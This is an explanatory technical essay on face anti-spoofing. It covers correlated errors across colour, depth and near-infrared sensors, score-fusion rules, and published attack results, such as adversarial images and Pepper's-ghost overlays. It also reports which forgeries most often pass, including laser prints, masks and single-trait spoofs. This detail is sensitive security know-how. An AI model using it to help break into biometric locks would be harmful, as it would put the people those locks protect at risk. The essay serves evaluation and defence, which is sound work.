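The difficulty of forging a face depends on the channel. In colour, some fakes work much better than others. Biggio and colleagues placed fake faces on a scale where 0 is the average score of impostors showing their own faces and 1 is the average score of the genuine person. Photographs taken with the victim's cooperation scored about 0.78 in one dataset and 0.91 in another. Photographs taken without it, and wearable masks, scored about 0.38. The matchers they used were much older than today's neural networks, which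 may well give mediocre photographs higher scores.

People rarely post depth maps of themselves online, so an attacker usually has to forge the depth channel without a copy to work from. Wu and colleagues did this with projected light instead of a sculpted surface, which means that forging depth may cost less than making a mask. Working out how to disturb a sensor or fool a network also takes skill, but repeating a published attack may take much less.

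### Three meanings of "independent"

Channels can be independent because they measure different physical properties. A printed face can have perfect colours but no protruding nose, and a depth camera can detect that. *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* reports that live and fake faces differ in more varied ways in infrared and depth than in colour, although it supports this only with example images. Separate measurements give the system more information, but they do not determine how often its detectors use it.

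The errors of the colour and depth checks are statistically independent if, among the spoofs in question, those that pass the colour check are no more likely than the others to pass the depth check. Otherwise, multiplying 10% by 10% gives the wrong rate of spoofs passing both checks.

Two channels are under separate control if nothing the attacker does to one changes the other. The claim that an attacker must make two forgeries depends on separate control, which neither different sensors nor independent errors guarantee.

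In their model of a system with several biometrics, Biggio and colleagues assume that each fake affects only the matcher it targets and that, for a given combination of fakes, the matchers' scores are independent. They do not assume that attackers choose their fakes independently, and someone who brings a fake finger may well bring a mask too. The assumptions are reasonable for a face and a finger, because a rubber fingertip doesn't affect the face camera. They are harder to justify for a face measured in colour and depth, because both sensors capture almost anything an attacker puts in front of the face. Results on faces combined with fingerprints may therefore overstate the robustness of systems that measure a face in several ways.

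### What correlation does to the arithmetic

Let p₁ be the probability that a spoof passes the colour check and p₂ the probability that it passes the depth check. A check fails when it lets a spoof through. If r is the correlation between the two failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the joint failure rate when errors are independent, and the other term adds the overlap due to correlation. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the square root is 0.09. At r = 0, both checks fail for 1% of spoofs. At r = 0.5, both fail for 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. At r = 1, the same spoofs pass both checks, so the rate is 10% and the depth check adds no protection.

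Two checks' errors can be correlated even when the checks have nothing in common. Suppose one attacker in five makes good spoofs, which pass each check half the time, independently, and the other four make spoofs that never pass. Each check then fails on 10% of spoofs. Both fail on a quarter of the good spoofs, or 5% of all spoofs, so r = 0.44. The errors are independent for each attacker but correlated across the whole group. The value of r therefore depends on the attacks tested, and a laboratory with a different mix of prints and masks would measure a different one.

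The correlation can also be negative, which is better for security. A face shown on a screen may look convincing in a colour image but almost black in a near-infrared one, because screens emit very little near-infrared light. If each check misses 10% of spoofs, r can fall to about −0.11, at which point no spoof passes both checks.

When the failure rates differ, r is easy to misread. If 10% of spoofs pass the colour check and 1% pass the depth check, r cannot exceed 0.30, a modest-looking value that it reaches only when every spoof that passes the depth check also passes the colour check. It is simpler to present the same spoofs to both checks and report how many pass both.

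An extra check also turns away more honest users. If each check wrongly refuses 2% of live faces, independently, the lock refuses 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of them. Correlation lowers this total. At r = 0.5, the two checks often refuse the same people, and the lock refuses about 3%. An operator who wants to stay at 2% overall with independent checks has to loosen each one until it refuses only about 1%, and looser checks let more spoofs through. If each check then accepts 14% of spoofs instead of 10%, the two together accept about 2% instead of 1%. A fair comparison between one sensor and two therefore holds the total refusal rate constant.

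### Shared cameras, borrowed boxes and masks

A structured-light system already has an infrared camera to record its dots, and the same camera can take a near-infrared picture of the face. The depth and near-infrared channels measure different things, but both depend on infrared light entering the same lens. Strong sunlight can wash out the picture and obscure the dots, so both checks may fail to get a usable capture of the same person. An attacker who controls the infrared light reaching the camera can also affect both channels. This does not always help the attacker, because light that shifts the apparent depth may leave visible traces in the near-infrared picture, depending on how the system separates the two captures.

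In the sequence that Wu and colleagues describe, colour and depth come from different cameras, but the depth check depends on the colour image because the lock uses a box found in that image to crop the depth map. If the room is too dark for the software to find a face in colour, the depth check cannot run, even though the depth map may be good. An attacker who manipulates the colour image also gains some influence over which surface the lock examines as the face. The lock could search the depth map separately and check that the two boxes agree, though this would take more computing.

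Some systems have no depth sensor and estimate depth from the colour image. Yu and colleagues describe spoof detectors that learn from "pseudo-depth" maps, which software generates as training targets. These targets can improve a detector by directing it towards shape instead of, say, the edge of a screen. But the estimated map is computed from the colour image and contains no new measurement. Any change to that image can therefore change the map, and an attacker needs to forge only the colour image. Yu and colleagues also consider channels generated from another channel less faithful and less stable than those from real sensors.

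An attacker needs only one mask to target colour, near-infrared and depth channels together, even when each has its own sensor and software. *UiAs* (2026) observes that high-fidelity masks can preserve a face's appearance, contours and depth structure together. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *DADM* that depth may offer no defence against a three-dimensional mask. Making a mask more carefully could improve both its colours and its relief, which would make the channels' errors positively correlated.

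A mask that changes every channel may not resemble a real face in all of them. Its surface may appear too cold in a thermal image, or its material may reflect near-infrared light differently from skin. Finding out which errors occur together requires trials with real masks in front of several sensors.

### Several detectors reading one image

A lock with a single colour camera can run a matcher, a spoof detector and any number of further detectors, but they all process the same image. Although they may make different errors, they do not give the lock separate measurements, and an attacker controls all their inputs by changing that one image.

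In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much a spoof detector protects a matcher. They altered camera images of spoofs showing one person so that the matcher would match them to someone else and the spoof detector would classify them as live. They used 1,000 pairs of images of different people. Because they altered the images after the camera had recorded the spoofs, the experiment resembles an injection attack more than a print held up to a camera.

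Eight earlier attack methods, aimed only at the matcher, fooled the three target matchers in 21% to 44% of cases. They fooled the two spoof detectors in at most 5.3% of cases, and a matcher and a detector together in at most 1.5%, so a serial design stopped nearly all of the attacks.

The new method, Reference-free Multi-level Alignment (RMA), optimises against the matcher and the spoof detector at once. To fool the matcher, it makes the altered image resemble the victim's at several layers of a substitute network as well as in the final embedding. To fool the spoof detector, it pushes the values inside a substitute detector in whichever direction raises the liveness score. It does not copy the internal values of one particular live photograph, because changes produced that way tend to work less well on other detectors. The gradients for the two goals can differ greatly in size, and the larger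 one then dominates, so RMA adjusts their weights at every step according to how far each loss has fallen.

The table gives RMA's results with AMEL, the harder of the two spoof detectors to fool. The "expected" column multiplies the two separate rates.

| Matcher | Fooled matcher | Fooled AMEL | Expected for both if independent | Fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 61.3% | 41.0% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
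| IRSE50 | 55.7% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 41.0% | 23.6% | 26.8% |

For IR152, the correlation is about 0.17, so the errors were fairly close to independent and multiplying the rates would have given nearly the right answer. The joint rate rose from about 1% to 29% because the attack succeeded more often against AMEL. An attacker who optimises for both components changes the rates that the probability argument multiplies.

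The paper also tests RMA by adding its parts one at a time. In a separate test, aligning several layers raised success against the IR152 matcher from 23.5% to 62.3%. With AMEL in place, the same change raised joint success only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Joint success rose to 14.7% once the attack also targeted the spoof detector, and then to 29.1% once it balanced the two goals.

RMA fooled the other spoof detector, IADG, in 94.4% of cases, and fooled both IADG and a matcher in 53% to 59%. Zhou and colleagues used IADG as the substitute detector in another experiment. If they also did so here, the attacker already had access to IADG, so the AMEL figures are better evidence about attacks on an unfamiliar detector.

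An attacker can also change a single image optically, before the light reaches the camera. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion in which a pane of glass reflects a faint second image over the scene behind it. The camera records one person's face with another's superimposed. The attack needs no access to the recognition software. It targets a matcher, a spoof detector and a morphing detector, which is meant to detect images blended from two people's faces, such as a passport photograph made to match both.

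With five matchers and 100 identities, the results varied widely. The table gives the share of frames matched to the person whose face was projected and the share matched to an uninvolved third person.

| Matcher | Projected person, FMR 5% | Third person, FMR 5% | Projected person, FMR 1% | Third person, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
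| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 6.7% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The paper's headline figure is a 32.75% acceptance rate for ArcFace, but most of the accepted frames matched the third person. Such matches are of little use to an attacker who wants to open a particular employee's account. Some may also be ordinary errors, because the threshold allows one false match in a hundred, and logins commonly use far stricter ones. However, an attacker gets more than one frame, so the acceptance rate per video also matters. When a video counted as a success if any sampled frame passed, buffalo_l accepted 27% of the videos at either threshold.

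The four morphing detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the frames when Fitzsimmons and Czajka set them to reject 3% of genuine faces. The three spoof detectors passed 80% to 96% of frames with a strong ghost, but they also passed 90% to 95% of frames without one, and the ghost made two of the three more likely to reject a frame. The faces behind the glass were pictures on a laptop screen, not live people, so a spoof detector should have rejected them even without the ghost. The training data for two of the detectors included screen spoofs. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that live subjects would not change their conclusions. That is hard to accept for the spoof detectors, because they were already failing to reject screen spoofs without the attack.

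The paper describes the attack as breaking all three components simultaneously, but it reports a separate rate for each and no joint rate. The joint rate cannot exceed the lowest of the three, so with buffalo_l at an FMR of 1% it is at most about 7%. If the errors were independent, it would be between 1% and 4%, depending on the detectors. This estimate is rough because the spoof detectors were tested on a smaller selection of frames.

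No depth sensor was used either. Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that DeepPixBiS, one of their spoof detectors, estimates depth, but Yu and colleagues list it among methods trained with live-or-spoof labels for each part of the image. Either way, it works from the colour picture. A real depth camera would add a separate measurement, but it might not stop a live attacker standing behind the glass. If infrared light passed through the pane undisturbed, the camera would record the real three-dimensional shape of the attacker's own face. In a lock that uses depth only to detect spoofs, that face could pass the depth check without any forged depth.

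## Why forging one channel can be enough

When a lock combines scores from several channels, an attacker's chances depend on the lock's fusion rule. Most research on this question concerns locks that check a face and a fingerprint. With these locks, it is easy to study what happens when someone forges only one trait, because an attacker can hold up a copy of the victim's face while pressing their own finger on the reader.

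### Rules for combining two scores

Suppose genuine users score 0.8 on both traits and strangers score 0.2 on both. The sum rule adds the scores and opens the lock if the total reaches a threshold, say 0.9. Genuine users get 1.6 and strangers get 0.4. An attacker who uses their own finger with a perfect copy of the victim's face gets 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the lock opens.

The product rule multiplies the scores, so one low score pulls the result down. An AND rule requires each score to reach a threshold, while an OR rule requires only one to reach it. A serial rule checks one trait first and checks the second only if the first score is inconclusive. The serial lock in the table opens at once if the first score is at least 0.7, denies access at once if it is at most 0.3, and otherwise uses the second score.

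| Rule | Opens if | Genuine user (0.8, 0.8) | Stranger (0.2, 0.2) | One perfect forgery (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total is at least 0.9 | opens | refuses | opens |
| Product | product is at least 0.2 | opens | refuses | refuses |
| AND | both scores are at least 0.5 | opens | refuses | refuses |
| OR | one score is at least 0.5 | opens | refuses | opens |
| Serial | first score is high, or first is unclear and second is at least 0.5 | opens | refuses | opens if the lock reads the forged trait first |

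The product rule stops the forgery only because its threshold is high enough. A threshold of 0.15 would let the attacker in, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

If a serial system runs the more accurate matcher first, most honest users get through quickly, but an attacker who forges that trait never faces the second check. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* used real spoofing attacks with fake faces and fingerprints to compare serial fusion with parallel fusion, which reads every trait before deciding. Both were vulnerable to an attack on a single trait, although serial fusion could offer a good compromise between accuracy, speed and robustness.

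Despite the results in this table, people use the sum rule because honest users sometimes give a bad sample. An employee with a wet finger might score 0.8 on the face and 0.2 on the fingerprint, which the sum rule accepts and the AND rule rejects. An attacker with one perfect forgery gets the same scores, so any rule that uses only the two scores must accept both people or reject both.

The likelihood-ratio rule takes a more statistical approach. It compares how often genuine users and strangers produce the observed scores. If the two scores are independent for each kind of person, the ratio is

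LR = [p(s₁ | genuine) / p(s₁ | stranger)] × [p(s₂ | genuine) / p(s₂ | stranger)],

and the lock opens if LR exceeds a threshold. When the designer knows these distributions exactly, no other rule refuses fewer genuine users for the same share of strangers accepted. But "strangers" here means people who present their own face and finger. The rule is optimal against them, and this says nothing about its performance against people who bring a forgery.

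### Assuming a perfect forgery

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, studied what happens when an attacker successfully spoofs one trait. They simulated the attack by drawing scores at random from those of genuine users, without making any fake fingers. Under the "worst-case" assumption that a spoof scores exactly like the genuine user, an attacker who forged only the fingerprint could often defeat both a weighted sum and the likelihood-ratio rule. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, add that every extra sensor gives an intruder another point to attack.

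The 2009 paper proposes two safer rules. Besides the match scores, both use the quality of each sample and the "intrinsic security" of each matcher, meaning how hard it is to spoof. The quality score was supposed to help distinguish fake traits from live ones. It might also help the employee with the wet finger, because a wet finger gives a low match score and a poor image, while an attacker's own clean finger gives a low match score and a good image. (An attacker could of course wet their finger too.)

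One of the rules extends the likelihood ratio by including spoofs among the impostors. It assumes that a fraction r of impostors try a spoof, that they are equally likely to try any combination of traits, and that a spoof of trait i fails with probability cᵢ. It also assumes that successful spoofs score like the genuine user and failed ones like a stranger. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, reports that the original experiments used r = 0.01, with c = 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the fingerprint. (He introduces c as the probability of success, but his formula only makes sense if it is the probability of failure.) With these values, the rule treats 99.4% of impostors as strangers, 0.40% as having successfully forged only the face, 0.13% only the fingerprint, and 0.07% both.

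These percentages look too small to matter, but they limit how much one trait can contribute. In the ordinary rule, an excellent face score might multiply LR by a million and drown out a terrible fingerprint score. In the extended rule, the denominator also contains the term

0.004 × p(face score | genuine) × p(fingerprint score | stranger),

which grows along with the numerator when the face looks genuine. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.004 = 250 times the likelihood ratio of the fingerprint alone. If the lock opens at a ratio of 1, even a perfect face cannot make up for a fingerprint score that is 1,000 times more likely to come from a stranger.

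The second rule uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees such as "fairly high" instead of a strict yes or no. Rodrigues and colleagues report that both rules resisted spoofs better than traditional fusion. However, somebody has to supply the security levels. Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that researchers had so far either judged these levels subjectively, as low, medium or high, or measured them with spoofed samples. The fraction r is no easier to obtain, since it depends on who will try to break in.

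### Why a poor forgery may pass

Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, tested how dangerous imperfect forgeries are to the likelihood-ratio rule, using a quantity they call fake strength. At strength 0, forged scores have the same distribution as strangers' scores, and at strength 1, the same distribution as genuine users' scores. In between, the mean and spread of the forged scores change linearly with fake strength.

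A simulation used scores from 517 people to test attacks on four systems, each pairing a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. One system, set to accept 1% of strangers, accepted more than half of the attackers who forged only the fingerprint once the forgery's strength exceeded 0.15. At that strength, the forged scores were still much closer to a stranger's than to the victim's. Forging only the face raised acceptance more slowly, but acceptance still exceeded 10% in all four systems when the forgery was good enough.

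A made-up example shows how such a weak forgery can work. Suppose strangers' fingerprint scores cluster tightly around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while genuine scores vary widely around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A forgery of strength 0.15 scores 0.29 on average. That is 4.5 standard deviations above the strangers' mean, so strangers almost never score that high. Genuine users rarely score that low, but they sometimes do when they place a finger badly. If both distributions are bell curves, a score of 0.29 is about 100 times more likely to come from a genuine user than from a stranger. The rule therefore counts the score as good evidence for the genuine user, even though it is a poor match.

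Akhtar and colleagues also modelled the scores as bell curves, and their result depends on the far tails, where such a model is least reliable. They set up and tested the rule on the same scores, which isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out other sources of error. Their result shows that a likelihood-ratio rule can be highly vulnerable to weak forgeries, but whether a particular lock is vulnerable depends on the scores that real forgeries get.

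### What real forgeries score

In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) tested the worst-case assumption against real attacks that used fake faces and fingerprints. They confirmed that forging one trait can be enough to fool a multimodal system, but found that the assumption can be too pessimistic. A designer who relies on it may reject an adequate system or choose an unnecessarily strict rule.

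Akhtar's thesis reports tests of a system that combines a face score and a fingerprint score in a weighted sum. With the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 1%, the system accepted 0.73% of strangers. When attackers used latex copies of the victim's fingerprint with their own faces, it accepted 64.91%. When they showed a photograph of the victim on a laptop screen and used their own fingers, it accepted 2.17%.

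The photographs were probably better copies than the fake fingerprints, since Akhtar found that their scores closely resembled those of genuine users. They did less damage because the fingerprint matcher separated people better than the face matcher did. An accurate matcher can still reject an attacker who forges the other trait, but if the attacker forges the accurate matcher's own trait, only the weaker matcher is left to reject them. This makes the more accurate channel the better target, although it is also the more valuable one for recognising honest users. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated forgeries of varying quality and found that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than a single matcher.

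To describe real forgeries, the 2016 paper by Biggio and colleagues models a forged score as

S_F = a S_G + (1 − a) S_I,

where S_G is a random genuine score, S_I is a random stranger's score and a lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case assumption is a = 1. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a forgery with a = 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Adding the attacker's own score of 0.2 on the other trait gives 0.82, which is below 0.9, so the attack fails. To succeed, the forgery has to score 0.7, which requires a to be at least 0.83.

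The value of a varies between forgeries, so the model also treats it as random, with its own mean and standard deviation. An earlier version that kept a fixed could not reproduce the scores of fake fingerprints, most of which were poor while a few were very good. The fitted values varied mainly with the type of forgery and much less with the sensor or matcher, so a designer can use them to simulate attacks on a system without making forgeries.

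The table applies some of the fitted values to the example. The last column gives the share of forgeries whose a exceeds 0.83, assuming that a follows the model's Beta distribution (bounded and bell-like) and that genuine and stranger scores stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

| Forgery | Mean of a | Standard deviation | Mean forged score | Share that opens the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cooperating victim on a laptop screen | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 82% |
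| Printed photo of a cooperating victim | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Latex or silicone finger, 2011 dataset | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 7% |
| Personal photo, or wearable mask | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.43 | almost none |
| Gelatin finger | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.6% |

The average printed photo fails because 0.67 + 0.2 is less than 0.9, yet half of the prints are accepted. Latex fingers and personal photos have nearly the same average score, but about one in fifteen latex fingers is accepted and practically no personal photos are. An attacker who can make and try several copies needs only one to be accepted, so the spread of scores matters as much as the average.

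### What safer rules cost

Biggio and colleagues then compared ten fusion rules on forgeries not used to build the model. The fake fingers came from a 2015 competition, and the fake faces were bent prints, prints with holes cut for the eyes, and videos on a mobile device. No dataset contained both traits for the same people, so they paired faces and fingers from different people at random. They set every rule to refuse 2% of genuine users. In each attack, the impostor forged one trait and used their own for the other.

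| Rule | Strangers accepted | Fake fingerprints accepted | Fake faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio with modelled forgeries | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Learned boundary with modelled forgeries | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

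The minimum rule compares the lower of the two scores with the threshold, so it is an AND rule with the same threshold for both traits. AND stopped a perfect forgery in the simple example, but in this test it accepted more than half of the fake fingerprints, more than any other rule. The results differ because the example assumed that every genuine user scores 0.8. Real users sometimes score badly on one trait, and to refuse only 2% of them, the lock needs a threshold low enough to accept those bad scores. Many strangers' scores also pass that threshold, so the attacker's own face is often accepted. Separate thresholds for the two matchers would probably help, especially if one is much more accurate, but the two checks together could still refuse only 2% of genuine users.

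The extended likelihood ratio, designed to resist spoofs, did worse than the ordinary one against both kinds of forgery. This is some evidence that designing for perfect forgeries can hurt performance when actual forgeries are mediocre. It is not quite a fair test of the original proposal, because this version left out sample quality, using only match scores, and assumed that half of all impostors forge a trait, compared with 1% in the original experiments.

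The last two rules, another likelihood ratio and a support vector machine, were trained on simulated forgeries with realistic values of a. The support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between genuine users and impostors, accepted the most fake faces. It accepted the fewest fake fingerprints, but that was still nearly 18% of them. The results varied greatly across the 25 random pairings and splits of the data, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points for fake fingerprints, so small differences between rules mean little.

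The plain product rule did surprisingly well. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to its acceptance region, which fits closely around the scores of genuine users. A rule trained only to reject strangers may draw its boundary around the strangers' scores and accept almost everything else, including the unusual combination of one very good score and one very bad one. They warn that the product rule's success depends on how the scores are distributed.

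With more than two samples, a system can treat a forgery as an outlier. In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016) combined four fingerprints and a face, and replaced zero to five of these samples with spoofs. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users refused.

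| Samples forged | Sum | Median | Filter using match and liveness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.42% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 2.32% | 0.87% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 5.71% | 1.20% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 7.52% | 3.91% | 1.39% |
| 5 | 12.24% | 10.03% | 1.81% |

The median is the middle of the five scores, so one or two forgeries barely change it. Once the attacker forges three, the middle score may come from a forgery, and the error rate rises sharply. The filter in the last column (a "1-median filter") plots each sample as a point by its match score and liveness score. It finds the centre of the five points, discards any that lie far from it and averages the rest. It works even when all five samples are forged, because their low liveness scores reveal the attack. However, the fingerprint spoof detector was trained on left-hand fingers from the same collection as the right-hand fingers in the test, so the table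 may not reflect how well the filter handles unseen attacks.

When nobody attacks, both robust methods have an equal error rate between 0.4% and 0.5%, compared with 0% for the sum rule. The test used only 85 artificial identities, however, which is too few to show that the sum rule's true rate is zero. The equal error rate was much higher, about 22%, when Wild and colleagues rejected a login if any one of the five spoof detections raised an alarm. Similarly, five independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of live samples would raise a false alarm in about 23% of honest logins.

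In the same experiment, the face was the better target, which is the opposite of Akhtar's finding. Under the sum rule, forging only the face gave an equal error rate of 7.33%, compared with 1.19% for forging only one fingerprint. Different matchers, different spoofs and the use of four fingers instead of one probably all contributed to the reversal, and Wild and colleagues also mention the poor quality of the face recordings. Neither trait is inherently weaker, so a manufacturer has to measure which one is more vulnerable in its own system.

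### From fingerprints to depth maps

An attacker who forges only a face still has a live finger, which scores like any other stranger's finger. In a lock that uses colour and depth, both sensors look at the same object, so if the attacker holds up a flat photograph, the depth camera records a flat sheet instead of a stranger's face. Suppose the lock matches identity in both channels and the flat sheet scores 0 in depth. Even a perfect photograph then scores only 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, and the sum rule rejects it. The attacker with the forged face got in because their own finger added 0.2.

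The model for forged scores does not cover this case, because a depth score of 0 would require a = −0.33, a worse match than a stranger. Studies of faces and fingerprints may therefore overstate the danger of flat photographs to a lock with a depth sensor. That conclusion assumes that the depth matcher gives a flat sheet a low score. A network trained only on faces could give it almost any score, so it is safer to check for flatness separately.

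A strong channel can still make up for a weak one. If depth identifies people less accurately than colour, a designer who tunes the lock on genuine users and strangers will probably give depth less weight. With weights of 0.8 for colour and 0.2 for depth, genuine users still score 0.8 and strangers 0.2, and the earlier threshold of 0.9 on the summed scores becomes 0.45. The perfect photograph now scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64, so the lock opens despite the flat depth map. The confidence weights that Chen and colleagues calculate for each capture could have the same effect if their network wrongly treated a flat map as a bad recording and reduced its weight.

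The AND rule is also less reliable when depth is used only to detect spoofs, because any live face then gets a good depth score. An attacker who shows the depth camera their own face might score 0.8 there without forging anything, and only has to make the colour image match the victim. This is harder than holding up a photograph, because a real face has to stay in view, but it still requires forging only one channel. If depth were also used to recognise the person, the attacker's own face would score about 0.2, and the AND rule would reject it.

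Median fusion needs at least three channels to protect against one forged score. The median of two scores is their average, so in a lock that uses colour and depth, median fusion gives the same decisions as the sum rule. Adding near-infrared would prevent one forged score from controlling the median, but a mask could forge all three channels at once.

Testing also has to change. Researchers could pair one person's face with another person's finger because an attacker can present exactly that combination. Pairing a colour image of the victim with a depth map of the attacker realistically represents an injection attack in which somebody replaces only one file, but it does not represent what two cameras record when somebody holds up a photograph or wears a mask. To measure how such spoofs score, researchers have to present them to both sensors and record the two channels together.

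## Photographs, screens and masks in front of several sensors

Two large collections of such joint recordings appeared at the end of the 2010s. CASIA-SURF covers 1,000 people, but its only spoofs are printed photographs, while WMCA covers 72 people and many more kinds of spoof. Both used Intel's RealSense SR300, a consumer camera that records colour, depth and near-infrared together, and WMCA added a thermal camera. The first error rates published for them come from detectors of 2019 and 2020, and newer networks may well do better, but the physical differences between paper, silicone and skin have not changed.

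### Flat and curved prints

A depth camera records a flat photograph as a plane, whatever picture is on it. If x and y give a point's position and z its distance from the camera, every point on the sheet satisfies z = ax + by + c. A detector can find the best-fitting plane and measure how far the points depart from it. These departures are large for a live face, because the nose stands about 30 mm in front of the cheeks, while those for a photograph come only from sensor noise. Tilting the photograph changes a and b but not the quality of the fit, and a sharper print makes no difference.

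Bending the paper helps the attacker more. If the bent face is 140 mm across and follows a cylinder of radius 90 mm, its edges lie 90 − √(90² − 70²) ≈ 33 mm behind its middle. A detector that compared only the nearest and farthest points would accept this as a face. However, paper hardly stretches, so it can curve in only one direction at a time. A line from forehead to chin stays straight on the bent sheet, while on a real face it runs over the nose, lips and chin. A detector that has learned the shape of a face should detect this difference.

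Holes in the print are more awkward. The holder's own eyes or nose show through them, and those parts look alive in every channel.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built CASIA-SURF, the dataset in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Large-scale Multi-modal Face Anti-spoofing*, by filming each person once without a spoof and six times holding a photograph of their own face. The photograph was flat or curved, with holes for the eyes, for the eyes and nose, or for the eyes, nose and mouth. They then removed everything outside the face so that a detector could not rely on the holder's hands or the background. They trained a network on three of the six spoofs and tested it on the other three, with 600 new people.

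| Channels | Spoofs accepted | Live faces refused | Live faces accepted if one spoof in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| Depth | 5.1% | 4.8% | 14.1% |
| Near-infrared | 15.0% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Colour and depth | 4.3% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| Colour and near-infrared | 14.4% | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| Depth and near-infrared | 1.5% | 8.4% | 24.3% |
| All three | 3.8% | 1.0% | 56.8% |

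Depth had the lowest average error of the single channels, as expected with paper spoofs, but it still accepted one in twenty of them. The results do not separate flat prints from curved ones, so it is unclear whether bending, holes or sensor noise caused these errors. Adding colour to depth left the average error at 5.0% and made the result at the strictest threshold slightly worse. All three channels together did much better than any pair, but at a threshold that accepted only one of these prints in 10,000, they would still have rejected 43% of live faces.

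Zhang and colleagues describe their infrared channel as a measure of the heat that a face radiates, but the WMCA paper describes the same camera's infrared channel as near-infrared, which is reflected light. With a true thermal camera, the prints might have been much easier to reject, at least where paper covered the skin.

### Screens and ink in near-infrared

Screens look almost black to a near-infrared camera because they emit very little near-infrared light. The camera's own lamps do not reveal the picture either, since the panel reflects their light in much the same way whatever it shows. A printed picture is visible only if the ink and the bare paper reflect different amounts of near-infrared light. Pictures from ordinary inkjet printers largely disappear, while those from laser printers remain visible.

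The WMCA dataset contains both kinds of print. George, Mostaani and colleagues recorded it at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, in seven sessions over five months, and describe it in *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019). It has 347 recordings of live faces and 1,332 of spoofs: 379 of silicone masks, 348 of screens, 200 of prints, 137 of rigid masks, 122 of mannequin heads, 75 of glasses and 71 of paper masks. The glasses have false eyes printed on them or are made entirely of paper.

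*The Invisible Threat* (George and Marcel, 2025), a later study on the same recordings, tested systems that enrol people with an ordinary photograph but capture them only in near-infrared at login. Such cross-spectral matching lets an operator keep an existing photo database and install cameras that work in the dark. Many researchers had assumed it also resists spoofs. The study used two research matchers, SSMB and DIU, and a commercial one. At a false match rate of 0.1%, all three recognised every honest user in the set used for choosing the threshold. The table shows how often they then matched spoofs to the person portrayed.

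| Spoofs and camera at login | SSMB | DIU | Commercial matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spoofs, visible light | 84.6% | 85.8% | 80.1% |
| All spoofs, near-infrared | 15.8% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Masks, visible light | 66.7% | 64.0% | 50.4% |
| Masks, near-infrared | 15.2% | 58.9% | 33.0% |
| Laser-printed photos, visible light | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Laser-printed photos, near-infrared | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |

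The rate for all spoofs fell sharply, mainly because screens and inkjet prints stopped working. But the average depends on how many of each spoof the dataset contains, and changing the camera made almost no difference to how well laser prints worked. George and Marcel explain this by the high near-infrared reflectance of laser prints. For a matcher, the contrast between printed and unprinted areas probably matters more than the total reflected light. Masks also became less effective, though for DIU the improvement was small.

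These figures describe matchers without a spoof detector. The commercial product came with one, which made the following errors on single images:

| Type of presentation | Error in visible light | Error in near-infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Screens accepted | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| Laser-printed photos accepted | 21.8% | 98.2% |
| Other prints accepted | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Paper masks accepted | 24.4% | 35.6% |
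| Rigid masks accepted | 39.6% | 56.0% |
| Silicone masks accepted | 39.0% | 81.9% |
| Live faces refused | 32.1% | 29.8% |

The researchers set the threshold on the test recordings, at the point where the two kinds of error were equal overall. A detector that rejects about 30% of live people is of little use for controlling entry, and a more lenient threshold would let in even more spoofs. Near-infrared rejected every screen but was much worse than visible light at rejecting silicone masks.

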